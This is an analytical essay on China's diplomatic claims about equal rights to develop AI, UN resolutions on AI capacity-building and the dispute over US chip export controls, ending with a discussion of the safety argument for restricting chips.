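The initiative is a national proposal that no other government voted on. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) forwarded it to the UN Secretary-General under agenda items that included sustainable development, biological weapons and cybercrime. Member states can circulate their own documents this way, so the initiative's status as a UN document does not imply that the UN endorses it.

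Two weeks after Xi's speech, Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 governments, including China's, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the opening session that countries "regardless of their size and scale have equal rights to develop and use AI", Reuters reported. A photograph in Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) shows Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary responsible for the chip controls, listening to him.

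### The paragraph on equality

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in the official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven proposals. The fourth, on equality, states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". The mention of social systems anticipates the objection that a government might forfeit this right by being communist or authoritarian.

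China then calls on countries to work together, share knowledge about AI and release the technology as open source. These proposals partly specify what the right involves, but open-source release applies to software and models, and a country still needs processors to run them.

In the rest of the paragraph, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers and disrupt the global AI supply chain. The initiative does not name any country or mention chips, computing power or the right to development. Its closest reference to chips is the term "supply chain".

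Most of this paragraph fits the narrower meaning of a right to develop AI, which is a right not to be obstructed. "Obstruct" and "barriers" both suggest interference. But a government can disrupt a supply chain simply by refusing to supply, so the sentence on supply chains comes closer to a claim on other countries' products. It does not create a duty to sell, because China objects only to disruption through monopolies or coercive measures. The United States could reply, as it could to resolution 79/80, that its controls are not coercive.

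The Chinese version differs from the English in ways that affect the argument. It says that all countries have equal rights, while the English says that they "should have" them. It also condemns "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI and "maliciously" cutting the supply chain, and describes the barriers as barriers to development.

"Maliciously" makes the Chinese version harsher in tone but narrower in scope. A government that restricts chips because it fears their military use could say that it has no malice and that the sentence therefore does not apply to it. The English version omits the word, possibly to sound more diplomatic, and so covers such restrictions whatever their motive.

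### Officials and state media on US controls

On the day of the announcement, China's Foreign Ministry avoided linking the initiative directly to the United States. Its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) listed opposition to exclusive groups among the core points but left out monopolies, coercive measures and the supply chain. In a separate statement that day, the Commerce Ministry condemned the new US rules as an abuse of export controls.

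In *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023), the state-run Global Times contrasted the initiative with a US "blockade" and described the US chip rules of the previous day. But one analyst it quoted, Ma Jihua, focused more on rule-making, saying that countries lagging behind in AI should help set the rules instead of having to follow other people's. The initiative supports this emphasis on rule-making, since its last proposal calls for more representation of developing countries in AI governance.

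Chinese state media found a different example of an exclusive group in the Bletchley summit. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions where "like-minded countries" were working together. Qin An, a Chinese security scholar, told Global Times this reflected an American strategy of forming a "small circle" of allies against China. He was objecting to China's possible exclusion from meetings, which selling China more chips would not have resolved.

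Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closer to mentioning chips at a press conference in March 2024. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that attempts to build a "small yard, high fence" in AI would be mistakes with historic consequences. The Biden administration used this phrase for its own policy of strictly guarding a small number of technologies. The newsletter AI Safety in China described the remark as veiled criticism of US technology policy, which seems right, because few listeners would have associated the phrase with any other government.

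By January 2025, Chinese officials were applying the language of rights directly to chip rules. When the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, Guo Jiakun said it was meant to deprive China and many other developing countries of their right to technological progress (Mo, 2025, *China voices opposition to US new export rules*). He added that AI should not become a "game for wealthy countries and individuals". The rule imposed licensing on much of the world, so Guo had better grounds for speaking about other countries than Chinese officials had in October 2023.

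### Equality alongside safety

The preamble asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". The proposal on safety calls for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk. It also says developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control at all times, and ensure that others can review, monitor and trace it. Another proposal asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible about military AI.

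Several of these requests overlap with what Western safety researchers want. Human control is close to the aim of alignment, which is to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Wang repeated the combination in March 2024, when he listed China's three principles for AI as safety, fairness and being a force for good. Safety included human control and better interpretability, and fairness included equal participation in developing AI.

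The initiative presents equality and safety as compatible mainly by treating equality as a principle for relations between states and safety as a matter for each country's developers and regulators. It does not make access to technology depend on passing a safety test, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty attaches a condition to the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

The initiative does not settle what should happen when a country wants to build powerful AI but does not test it properly. Other countries could help it with testing, and the initiative does call for assistance with governance. They could also withhold chips until it complied, but the equality paragraph seems to discourage this. China also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Such an institution could in principle choose between these responses, but the initiative does not specify its powers.

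### Xi's complaints to Biden

Xi spoke much more directly to President Biden in private when they met at the Filoli Estate near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, four weeks after the Belt and Road Forum. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), records Xi as saying that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests. He said that stifling China's technological progress was a move to contain its development and "deprive the Chinese people of their right to development".

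He also said that external forces would not stop China's development. The two statements are in some tension, because the more confident China is that the controls will fail, the harder it is to show that they deprive its people of anything. Both statements can be true if the controls slow development without stopping it, but the complaint then depends on how long the delay is and whom it harms.

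Biden replied that the United States would continue to stop others from using advanced American technology to undermine its national security, according to ICAS (2023), a think tank that compared the two leaders' statements. In the Chinese readout, he also denied seeking to contain or suppress China's development. The two presidents still agreed to start government talks on AI, so Xi did not make cooperation on its risks conditional on ending the controls.

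Xi Jinping and Joe Biden spoke by telephone on 2 April 2024. According to the Chinese readout (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), Xi accused the United States of a string of measures to suppress China's trade and technology and said that its list of sanctioned Chinese companies was getting longer. He said China would not "sit back and watch" if Washington insisted on containing China's high-tech development and "depriving China of its legitimate right to development".

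Export Compliance Daily reported in *Biden, Xi Hold Phone Call, Talk Tech Trade Restrictions* (2024) that, according to the White House, Biden promised to keep protecting national security "without unduly limiting trade and investment". China complains of "undue" restrictions in its UN resolution, so both governments say that controls should not go too far.

The holder of the right changed from "the Chinese people" to "China" between the two conversations. A right held by the people is easier to defend under the 1986 Declaration, while a right held by China is closer to the state-held right that the United States rejects. Chinese officials do not seem to consider the difference important. After the presidents met in Lima in November 2024, Xinhua's *Xi says U.S. must not cross four red lines* (2024) listed "China's development right" as a red line, while the official readout also referred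 to the Chinese people's right.

It is unclear when this right became a red line. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs later said that Xi had already set out all four red lines in Bali in November 2022, about a month after the first AI chip controls. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that Lima appeared to be the first time a president had raised it. Readouts from between the two meetings give some support to the Lowy Institute's view. Xi mentioned red lines in general in November 2023 and called Taiwan the first of them in April 2024, but he did not describe the right to development as one in either readout.

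In Lima, the phrase "right to development" meant guaranteed access to cutting-edge technology for industries such as semiconductors and AI, according to The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024). This reading is plausible but much narrower than the Declaration's idea of development. According to the White House, a US official who briefed reporters on the meeting said Xi's objections were no surprise and that the controls covered high-end chips and equipment that others might use against the United States or its allies.

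### From a grievance to a right of all states

At Filoli, Xi asked for "an equal, fair and nondiscriminatory environment for Chinese businesses". In the initiative, China claims equality for every country, and it gains a good deal by making this broader claim.

The broader claim does not depend on proof of harm, so China's position as one of the two leading AI powers does not weaken it. It also gives other governments a reason to care, because a country that has never tried to buy an advanced chip may still want a rule that protects its future access. Since the initiative names no country, a government can welcome it without appearing to side against the United States. Within weeks, Chinese officials said the initiative had received positive responses abroad, according to Global Times, though such responses commit governments to very little.

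The broader claim also puts the burden of explanation on Washington. The US government can fairly easily justify to its allies keeping the best American processors from China's armed forces, but it looks as if it is defending privilege when the debate is about whether poor countries should have the same right to AI as rich ones. Accepting that right does not settle whether China's armed forces should have the processors. A government can believe in equal rights to AI and still think that a particular buyer is dangerous, just as it can support free trade and refuse to sell arms to an enemy.

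A general right also gives China less to demand. Few governments would disagree that all countries may develop AI, partly because agreeing does not oblige anyone to issue a licence. "Equal" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the United States must treat all foreign buyers alike, in which case a worldwide ban would satisfy it, or that foreign buyers must have the same access as American ones, which would rule out most controls on AI chips. China's complaint depends on something like the second meaning, but the first is easier for other exporting countries to accept.

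Observers outside China have often interpreted its broader claim as a call for inclusion. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), a brief from Singapore's East Asian Institute, summarises China's position as supporting a central role for the UN and equal opportunities for developing countries to advance AI. Chinese scholars sometimes also discuss the rivalry with the United States. In *Plugging the intelligence gap*, Sun and He describe the US "small yard with high fences" policy as an attempt to hinder China's AI, and warn that it may push global AI governance towards confrontation.

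### The 2025 plan and the 2026 white paper

Chinese leaders continued for a time to raise supply chains as part of the argument. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Premier Li Qiang called for free trade in equipment, stable supply chains and a non-discriminatory environment for AI, according to Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024). The call for free trade in equipment is closer to a demand for chips than anything in the initiative.

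A year later, the same conference published a thirteen-point plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which is longer and more practical than the initiative. It omits the initiative's equal right to develop AI, its objections to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, and its mention of the supply chain. China wrote that it "opposed" something in four sentences of the initiative's English version, but the plan does not use the word.

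The new material is about infrastructure. China calls for faster construction of computing power and data centres around the world, common technical standards for computing power, and help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". It wants countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", but does not say who imposed them. Chips appear once, in a passage that recommends low-power ones to save energy.

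The plan also calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The word "non-sensitive" implies that governments may hold back sensitive technology, much as China accepted in its 2024 working paper that states may control dual-use goods. The US government would certainly describe its leading AI chips as sensitive.

China probably softened the language because it wanted members for a new organisation. On the day the plan came out, Li proposed WAICO, the intergovernmental AI body that China founded a year later. Ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries took part in the conference, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Some of their governments would have been reluctant to support a text that attacked the United States. But China had not abandoned the 2023 initiative. At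 the same conference, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that it provided a "blueprint and direction" for AI governance (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

China's State Council Information Office repeated the accusations in a June 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. The paper accuses "some countries" of starting "tech wars", severing industrial supply chains and imposing illegal unilateral sanctions. It says they have built "small yards with high walls" and "overstretched the concept of national security" to hold back other countries' economic and technological progress. The charge of overstretching is useful to China because it lets China treat the American measures as a cover for competition while accepting that some security measures, including its own, are legitimate.

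These accusations are in a chapter on the state of the world, and the passages on AI are much milder. In them, China says that AI governance should respect a "red line of security and ethics" and follow a spirit of openness, shared outcomes and "equal rights". The government does not state that chip controls violate those rights, although a reader could easily draw that conclusion from the two chapters. The white paper also mentions the "rights to development, voice, and decision-making" of Global South countries. Here too, the rights belong to countries, and the context is their influence in international affairs.

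| Subject | 2023 initiative | 2025 plan | 2026 white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | Every country may develop and use AI | Absent | A principle of AI governance |
| Exclusive groups | Opposed where they obstruct AI | Absent | Condemned in general terms |
| Sanctions and coercion | "Unilateral coercive measures" | Absent | "Unilateral sanctions", in general terms |
| Supply chains | "Global AI supply chain" | Absent | "Industrial supply chains" |
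| Computing power | Absent | More construction and common standards | Absent |
| Human control | Required for all AI | "Controllability" as an objective | Required for weapon systems |

None of the three texts combines a right to AI with a demand for computing power. The 2025 plan comes closest to setting out what poorer countries need, but it presents this as a matter of cooperation and only encourages the leading AI countries to provide it. China's own spending is therefore important. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a comment on the white paper from the British think tank Chatham House, describes China as balancing global ambitions against financial restraint.

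In a July 2026 report on AI governance, Fudan University in Shanghai listed what holds many developing countries back: poor infrastructure, the high cost of access to technology, weak support for local languages, limited capacity to govern AI and too little say in international rules. The list did not include export controls, though they could raise the cost of access.

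## The UN resolution on AI capacity-building, 2024

China issued the 2023 initiative alone, so no other government had to accept or reject it. In 2024 it took a resolution to the UN General Assembly on AI capacity-building, which means help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July as resolution 78/311. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. The US was restricting sales of AI chips to China at the time and has opposed China's resolutions on peaceful uses of technology.

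To get that support, China dropped the wording most relevant to the chip dispute. An earlier Chinese draft criticised sanctions and unilateral trade measures. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), does not mention chips, compute, export controls, unilateral coercive measures or the right to development.

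### The American resolution of March 2024

The General Assembly had already adopted a US resolution on AI, resolution 78/265, on 21 March 2024. It was the Assembly's first on AI and passed by consensus with 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, had been working since December to win China's support, and that American negotiators accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. China became a co-sponsor at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

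The American resolution is mainly about making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". It calls on countries to protect personal data, safeguard human rights and monitor AI for risks. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, also lists capacity-building and closing the digital divide among the resolution's aims. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) that these aims answered the priorities of many developing countries.

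The United States could therefore argue that it had already addressed the subject of China's resolution, and a State Department spokesperson did so that May. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building.

Resolution 78/311 reaffirms the American resolution in its preamble and repeats its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". By endorsing the American text in March, China accepted that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights applies to the development of AI. The United States endorsed the Chinese text in July and so accepted that countries should have equal opportunities to develop AI, though neither resolution is binding.

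### What China dropped from its draft

The best evidence of what China originally wanted is *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* (Lynch, 2024), an article for the development news outlet Devex. Lynch saw a draft of the Chinese resolution in May 2024, about six weeks before the Assembly adopted the final version. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | China's draft, May 2024 | Resolution 78/311 |
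|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | "Deep concern" about unilateral coercive measures | Concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter |
| Trade | Countries should refrain from unilateral economic, financial or trade measures that could hinder AI innovation | No such request |
| Sovereignty | "Sovereign equality" and "non-interference in internal affairs" apply to AI | Neither phrase |
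| Human rights | No reference | Five references, two of them in the titles of earlier UN documents |
| Role of the UN | A central role in shaping a framework for AI capacity-building | An "important role" in AI capacity-building |
| Open-source AI | Countries should scale up its use | Countries should consider "the benefits and risks" when scaling up its use |

American and European delegates called the draft "unbalanced" because it left out human rights. The United States also said it would oppose any language challenging its right to impose sanctions. These objections probably explain most of the changes, since the final text meets both.

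The dropped request about trade measures would have been the most useful to China in the chip dispute. The chip controls are trade measures that the United States imposed unilaterally, partly to slow some Chinese AI work. Unlike resolution 79/80 on peaceful uses, the request would not have required China to show that the controls were coercive or illegal.

Resolution 78/311 retains a weaker version of the request indirectly, by reaffirming the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which all UN members adopted in 2015. In that document, governments urged each other to refrain from unilateral economic, financial or trade measures that conflict with international law and impede development. The United States accepted that wording, but it can still argue that its controls do not break international law.

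The draft made no reference to human rights, so it probably never included the right to development. China made its human rights argument that spring in a separate negotiation over the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration on digital technology that leaders were due to approve in September. According to Lynch, China proposed calling economic development the "primary and basic human right". It also wanted states to stop abusing unilateral coercive measures that weaken other countries' ability to build a digital economy, and described such measures as a systemic violation of human rights.

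This amendment comes closer than anything in resolution 78/311 to the claim that chip controls violate the right to development. The two diplomats leading the compact negotiations left many of China's amendments out of the draft they circulated in early May. So China had met resistance to this kind of language in the compact negotiations before it gave up similar language in the negotiations on the resolution.

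China had hoped for a vote on its resolution in May, but the talks continued into June. They included bilateral exchanges and four rounds of consultations with member states, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). Lynch reported that the whole exercise irritated some delegations because they saw the rival resolutions as an attempt by the two largest powers to impose their visions on everyone else and prejudge the talks on the compact.

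The draft that China submitted on 25 June had 28 sponsors, including Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan, but no Western governments. Within a week, it had more than 140. Zhang (2024) described the United States as a "last-minute addition" in the China Daily report *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*. The UN General Assembly's catalogue entry for the draft lists the United States as a sponsor, along with Britain, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

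China could almost certainly have won a vote on a harsher text, as it has on peaceful uses. But the United States could have dismissed a resolution it voted against more easily than this one, which it co-sponsored. China seems to have valued US co-sponsorship more than stronger language.

### How both governments can claim the text

In the preamble, the Assembly emphasises that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing, deploying and using AI. The 2023 initiative refers to equal rights, a stronger term. A Chinese diplomat can still argue that a company lacks equal opportunity if it needs a licence because its parent is headquartered in Beijing. The preamble of the 1986 Declaration also treats equality of opportunity for development as something nations are entitled to, so China can connect the resolution to it fairly easily.

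An American diplomat can reply that an opportunity to develop AI does not entitle a country to American processors. The only rights mentioned in the resolution's sentence on these opportunities are "intellectual property rights", which it requires states to respect. Companies in rich countries own much of the intellectual property in AI, and this requirement protects them from having to share it. The sentence says member states should enjoy the opportunities, but the Assembly avoided calling them a right, so the United States could keep its position that states have no human rights.

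The Assembly also notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and global cooperation. This is apparently what remains of the complaint about unilateral coercive measures. The sentence gives no example of such an action, so China and the United States can read it differently. China can read it as covering sanctions without Security Council approval, which it regards as illegal. The United States regards its export controls as legal and can accept the sentence as a warning about something else, such as cyberattacks on AI companies.

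Resolution 78/311 twice refers to the transfer of technology to developing countries "on mutually agreed terms", which gives sellers the same protection as the draft covenant on the right to development. This seems at first to favour the United States, since a country can refuse a sale by rejecting its terms.

But the US government is not usually the seller. Nvidia wants to sell chips to willing Chinese customers, and the government prevents the sale. China can argue that the buyer and seller had agreed their terms and that a third party interfered. The United States could answer that the paragraph encourages member states to increase cooperation, so the agreement could be one between governments. It could also answer that a contract normally assumes the sale is legal, which makes a required licence one of its terms. On balance, the phrase gives China little support, because the paragraph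 only encourages cooperation and does not ask governments to permit every sale a company would like to make.

China has a better argument in the sixth numbered paragraph. There the Assembly calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. The preamble lists sale and procurement among the stages of that life cycle, along with design and development.

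"Non-discriminatory" is the most awkward word in the resolution for the United States, because its chip controls openly distinguish between buyers by country. The United States can reply that the paragraph concerns AI systems, while chips are components also used for weather forecasting and video games. This is a narrow answer, since nobody can develop a large AI system without chips. The United States can also argue that treating buyers differently is discrimination only if they pose the same risk.

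In the fourth numbered paragraph, the Assembly calls on states to "lift obstacles", including by expanding access to infrastructure. The paragraph's stated aim is universal digital connectivity, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of people without internet access. The wording could also be taken as a reference to chip controls, especially as data centres are infrastructure.

The broadest American defence is that the resolution covers only non-military AI. The Assembly states that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Washington justifies the chip controls chiefly on military grounds, so it can argue that they fall outside the resolution. China can answer that most of the affected customers are commercial companies with civilian products. The exclusion does not obviously extend to a ban on civilian sales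 that might one day help an army.

The Assembly did not address that problem by saying who decides when the same chip has both civilian and military uses, or how strong the suspicion of military use must be. The US mission to the UN could therefore say that the Chinese resolution fitted the vision Washington had set out in March, as Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reported.

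### Fu Cong's reading of the resolution

On the day the Assembly adopted the resolution, Fu used it to argue against American policy. At a press conference, he thanked the United States for its positive role in the negotiations, then criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He said that an inclusive business environment was important and added, "We don't think the actions taken by the US align with that principle". He urged the United States to lift what he called sanctions.

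The investment rule restricts where Americans may invest, while the chip controls restrict what companies may sell. Zhang's China Daily article mentions the export controls on AI chips as background, but Fu's quoted remarks do not mention them. Fu's argument extends to them easily, because both measures treat Chinese companies differently from most others.

Fu's criticism is a reasonable reading of the sixth paragraph. A rule that singles out China is hard to reconcile with a "non-discriminatory" environment, and the paragraph makes no exception for security. The resolution gives less support to his call for Washington to lift the measures, since the Assembly did not identify any measure as discriminatory or ask any country to withdraw one. The paragraph also describes an environment for safe and trustworthy AI, a condition Fu left out when he summarised it to the Assembly.

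Fu also said that China had wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. In the resolution, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, a role it has had for decades. On AI governance, the Assembly asks only that developing countries take part effectively in international processes and forums, and does not say that the UN should run them. The United States had resisted giving new UN bodies power over AI, and this wording did not require it to change its position.

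Xinhua wrote that the resolution "fully embodies" the core principles of the 2023 initiative. Both texts call for people-centred AI, help for developing countries and a greater voice for them in governance. But the resolution omits the initiative's objections to exclusive groups, monopolies, coercive measures and supply-chain disruption, which came closest to addressing the chip controls. It also refers to equal opportunities where the initiative refers to equal rights, and because it excludes military AI, it omits the initiative's call for prudence in that field.

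The same report described more than 140 countries as "saying yes", although there was no vote. Those countries co-sponsored the text. The other members did not object, which shows that they could tolerate it but gives little evidence of how they understood it. The South Centre (2024), a research organisation that developing countries set up, summarised the Assembly's aims in general terms, as fostering cooperation on capacity-building and ensuring that AI is ethical, equitable and beneficial to all.

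Chinese diplomats at the UN usually discuss AI in connection with development or governance, not as part of the rivalry with the United States. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) coded 794 documents of Chinese speeches there from 2024 and 2025 by theme and counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as each of the other themes. Of the 412 overlaps, 165 were with development and 121 with governance. Only 7 were with hegemony and the West, or 8 if references to the United States are included.

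These numbers may understate the criticism, because Chinese diplomats often refer to American policy indirectly. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote passages that condemn "decoupling" and "small circles" without naming a country. Still, the pattern matches China's conduct in 2024, when it kept the resolution mild enough for almost any country to support and left its ambassador to apply it to American policy when speaking to journalists.

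### The action plan and the group of friends

In early September 2024, two months after the resolution was adopted without a vote, China followed up with a workshop on AI capacity-building in Shanghai, held with the UN Secretariat. Nearly 40 countries sent representatives. In a message to the workshop, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI capacity was concentrated in "a handful of powerful companies" and even fewer countries, according to Global Issues' *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024).

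Later that month, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a high-level meeting at the UN. China offered to help developing countries build AI infrastructure and to run short and medium-length training courses for them, partly online. The training offer was firmer, since in the translation by Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, China "will organise" the courses but is "willing to cooperate" on infrastructure.

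This difference affects access to compute, because running large models requires processors, while civil servants can be trained with teachers and a classroom. To provide other countries with compute, China would have to supply its own chips, buy chips from others or give foreign users access to its data centres. The American controls make all of these harder by leaving Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips. China could reasonably argue that the controls indirectly harm poorer countries, though it would first have to show that it would otherwise have shared the chips.

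Wang also brought back some of the language that China had left out of the resolution. He called for "openness without building walls" and "interconnectivity without decoupling", and said that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony. The speech made China's view of American policy clear to countries interested in the training programme, and because it was a national speech, they did not have to endorse it.

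China then promoted a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, as Fu told the Security Council in December 2024. Groups of friends are informal circles of governments that meet at the UN to support a cause. They can coordinate positions and organise events, but they have no authority to make other members provide money or equipment. The group therefore gave China a regular audience on AI at the UN, but left other bodies to decide who would pay for compute.

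### What the Secretary-General reported about compute

At the end of resolution 78/311, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on the "unique challenges" developing countries face in AI capacity-building, and to make recommendations, at its eightieth session, which began in September 2025. The Secretary-General was to do this "within existing resources, processes and documents", so the Assembly provided no new money and did not require a separate report.

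Guterres's July 2025 UN report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, covers much of the subject. He wrote it in response to a request in the Global Digital Compact, not the one in resolution 78/311, but it is still the most useful UN document for testing the claim that a lack of chips holds poorer countries back.

Guterres writes that AI development "relies heavily on access to compute capacity" and that countries need a minimum of computing infrastructure, open to both the public and private sectors. This would let them adapt existing models to local needs and would strengthen their autonomy. He includes data storage, energy and a stable internet connection in this minimum, because processors are of little use without them.

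How much compute a country needs depends on what it wants to do. The report sorts countries into five tiers:

- **Tier 0:** countries with weak connectivity, little compute, unstable energy and few experts.
- **Tier 1:** countries with basic compute in universities or government institutions and some early trials of AI.
- **Tier 2:** countries with national data centres or mid-sized computing clusters.
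- **Tier 3:** countries that use AI widely and have access to advanced cloud systems.
- **Tier 4:** countries that develop their own large models and have substantial compute at home.

For the two lowest tiers, Guterres recommends a small amount of local compute supplemented by cloud services. He attributes the shortage there mainly to a lack of money, because investors expect too little return for the risk and governments have to rely on their own revenue, aid or philanthropy. Skills and planning are also scarce. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59 per cent of all UN members. The report's section on needs does not mention export controls.

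Advanced hardware appears as a requirement for countries moving from the third tier to the fourth. Export controls on the most powerful chips are most likely to matter at that level, where a government or company wants to train its own large model. This supports China's complaint about unequal opportunities for countries that want to work at the frontier of AI, including China itself. It gives much less support to the claim that the controls are a main cause of the AI gap in the poorest countries.

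Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1. He was sceptical of some larger promises, noting that several recent announcements had no identified source of money. For example, an African summit had resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. Even if that fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

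A second UN report that month, *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025), was also written for a different resolution. It cites a proposal from the UN's trade and development body for a global AI facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Countries would share the facility's computing power instead of each buying their own.

Such a facility would reduce the cost for poorer countries but would still be subject to export controls. It would probably need American-designed chips, and under the rule of November 2026 the seller would need a licence if it knew that the facility would provide Chinese companies with compute above the threshold. Members would have to limit Chinese companies' use or persuade the US government to approve it. A dispute about sales to China could then delay a project meant mainly for other countries, which is the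 kind of indirect harm on which China's argument depends.

By July 2026 the UN had made more progress on sharing expertise than on paying for infrastructure. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Guterres said computing power remained heavily concentrated in a few countries and companies. He promised to present recommendations for the Global Fund soon, so the fund was still a proposal two years after resolution 78/311.

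The United States had meanwhile become less interested in the UN route. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that many international governance efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" and were open to Chinese Communist Party influence. The administration preferred to spread American AI technology and standards through exports. Developing countries could also get compute this way, but as customers of American companies and on terms Washington could change.

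## How Chinese diplomats answer the safety case for chip controls

The UN General Assembly has treated AI mainly as a means of development, while the Security Council has debated it as a possible danger, in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025. In the first two debates, Chinese ambassadors warned about AI escaping human control and complained about technology barriers. Their complaints are relevant to the claim that restricting chips makes the world safer, although no American speaker at either meeting put that claim to them.

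### The argument for buying time

Washington justifies its chip controls chiefly on military grounds. The safety argument comes mainly from people who build or study AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it in January 2026 in an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. He proposed slowing autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, so that democracies could build powerful AI more carefully and still get there first. The argument has five premises:

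1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if its developers fail to align it.
2. Training the most advanced AI takes large numbers of chips that few companies can make.
3. Denying those chips to a rival widens the leader's margin.
4. The leader will spend at least some of that margin on safety.
5. A state that can reduce the danger this way is entitled to do so, even if other countries bear much of the cost.

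The fifth premise often goes unstated. Without it, the other four show that denying chips would work, but not that one government may impose the policy on others.

The premise about catastrophe has serious support. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Council in September 2025 that nobody knows how to reliably align and control even the most advanced existing AI. If AI surpasses human abilities before scientists solve this, he said, it could operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He urged governments to plan for this even if the probability is small, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate.

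Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had given the Council a similar warning two years earlier. He said that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction, and that finding a reason for a superintelligence to protect humanity might take decades. He was speaking for himself, but China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked him for his insights later that morning, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

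Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with this kind of warning at the UN Security Council in December 2024 (*9821st meeting*, 2024). He said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, because it could not really reason or plan. He also expected guardrails to keep future superintelligent systems under control. AI systems have since become much better at reasoning and planning, which weakens his first argument.

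The premise about chips depends on how developers train AI now. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told the United Nations debate in 2025 that most investment had gone into ever larger datasets and more computing power. She called for methods that learn from far less data, partly so that more countries could take part. If such methods worked for the most advanced models, denying a rival chips would restrain it much less.

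Rhodium Group's estimate that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute supports the premise about the leader's margin. But an advantage in compute helps only if it produces a lead in AI models, and Chinese models have kept close. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese startup, released Kimi K3, which it said would be the world's largest open-source model (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). American companies also accuse Chinese developers of illicit "distillation", training a model on the output of a stronger one. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. If the accusation is correct, Chinese developers are reducing the American lead by a method that chip controls do not prevent.

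The premise that American companies would use their lead to make AI safer seems the weakest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI development to the UN Security Council in 2023 as the work of a small number of firms competing with one another. Keeping chips from a Chinese company does not slow an American company's domestic rivals. Amodei answers that democracies can manage competition among their own companies through regulation and industry standards, but this requires a government that wants to regulate.

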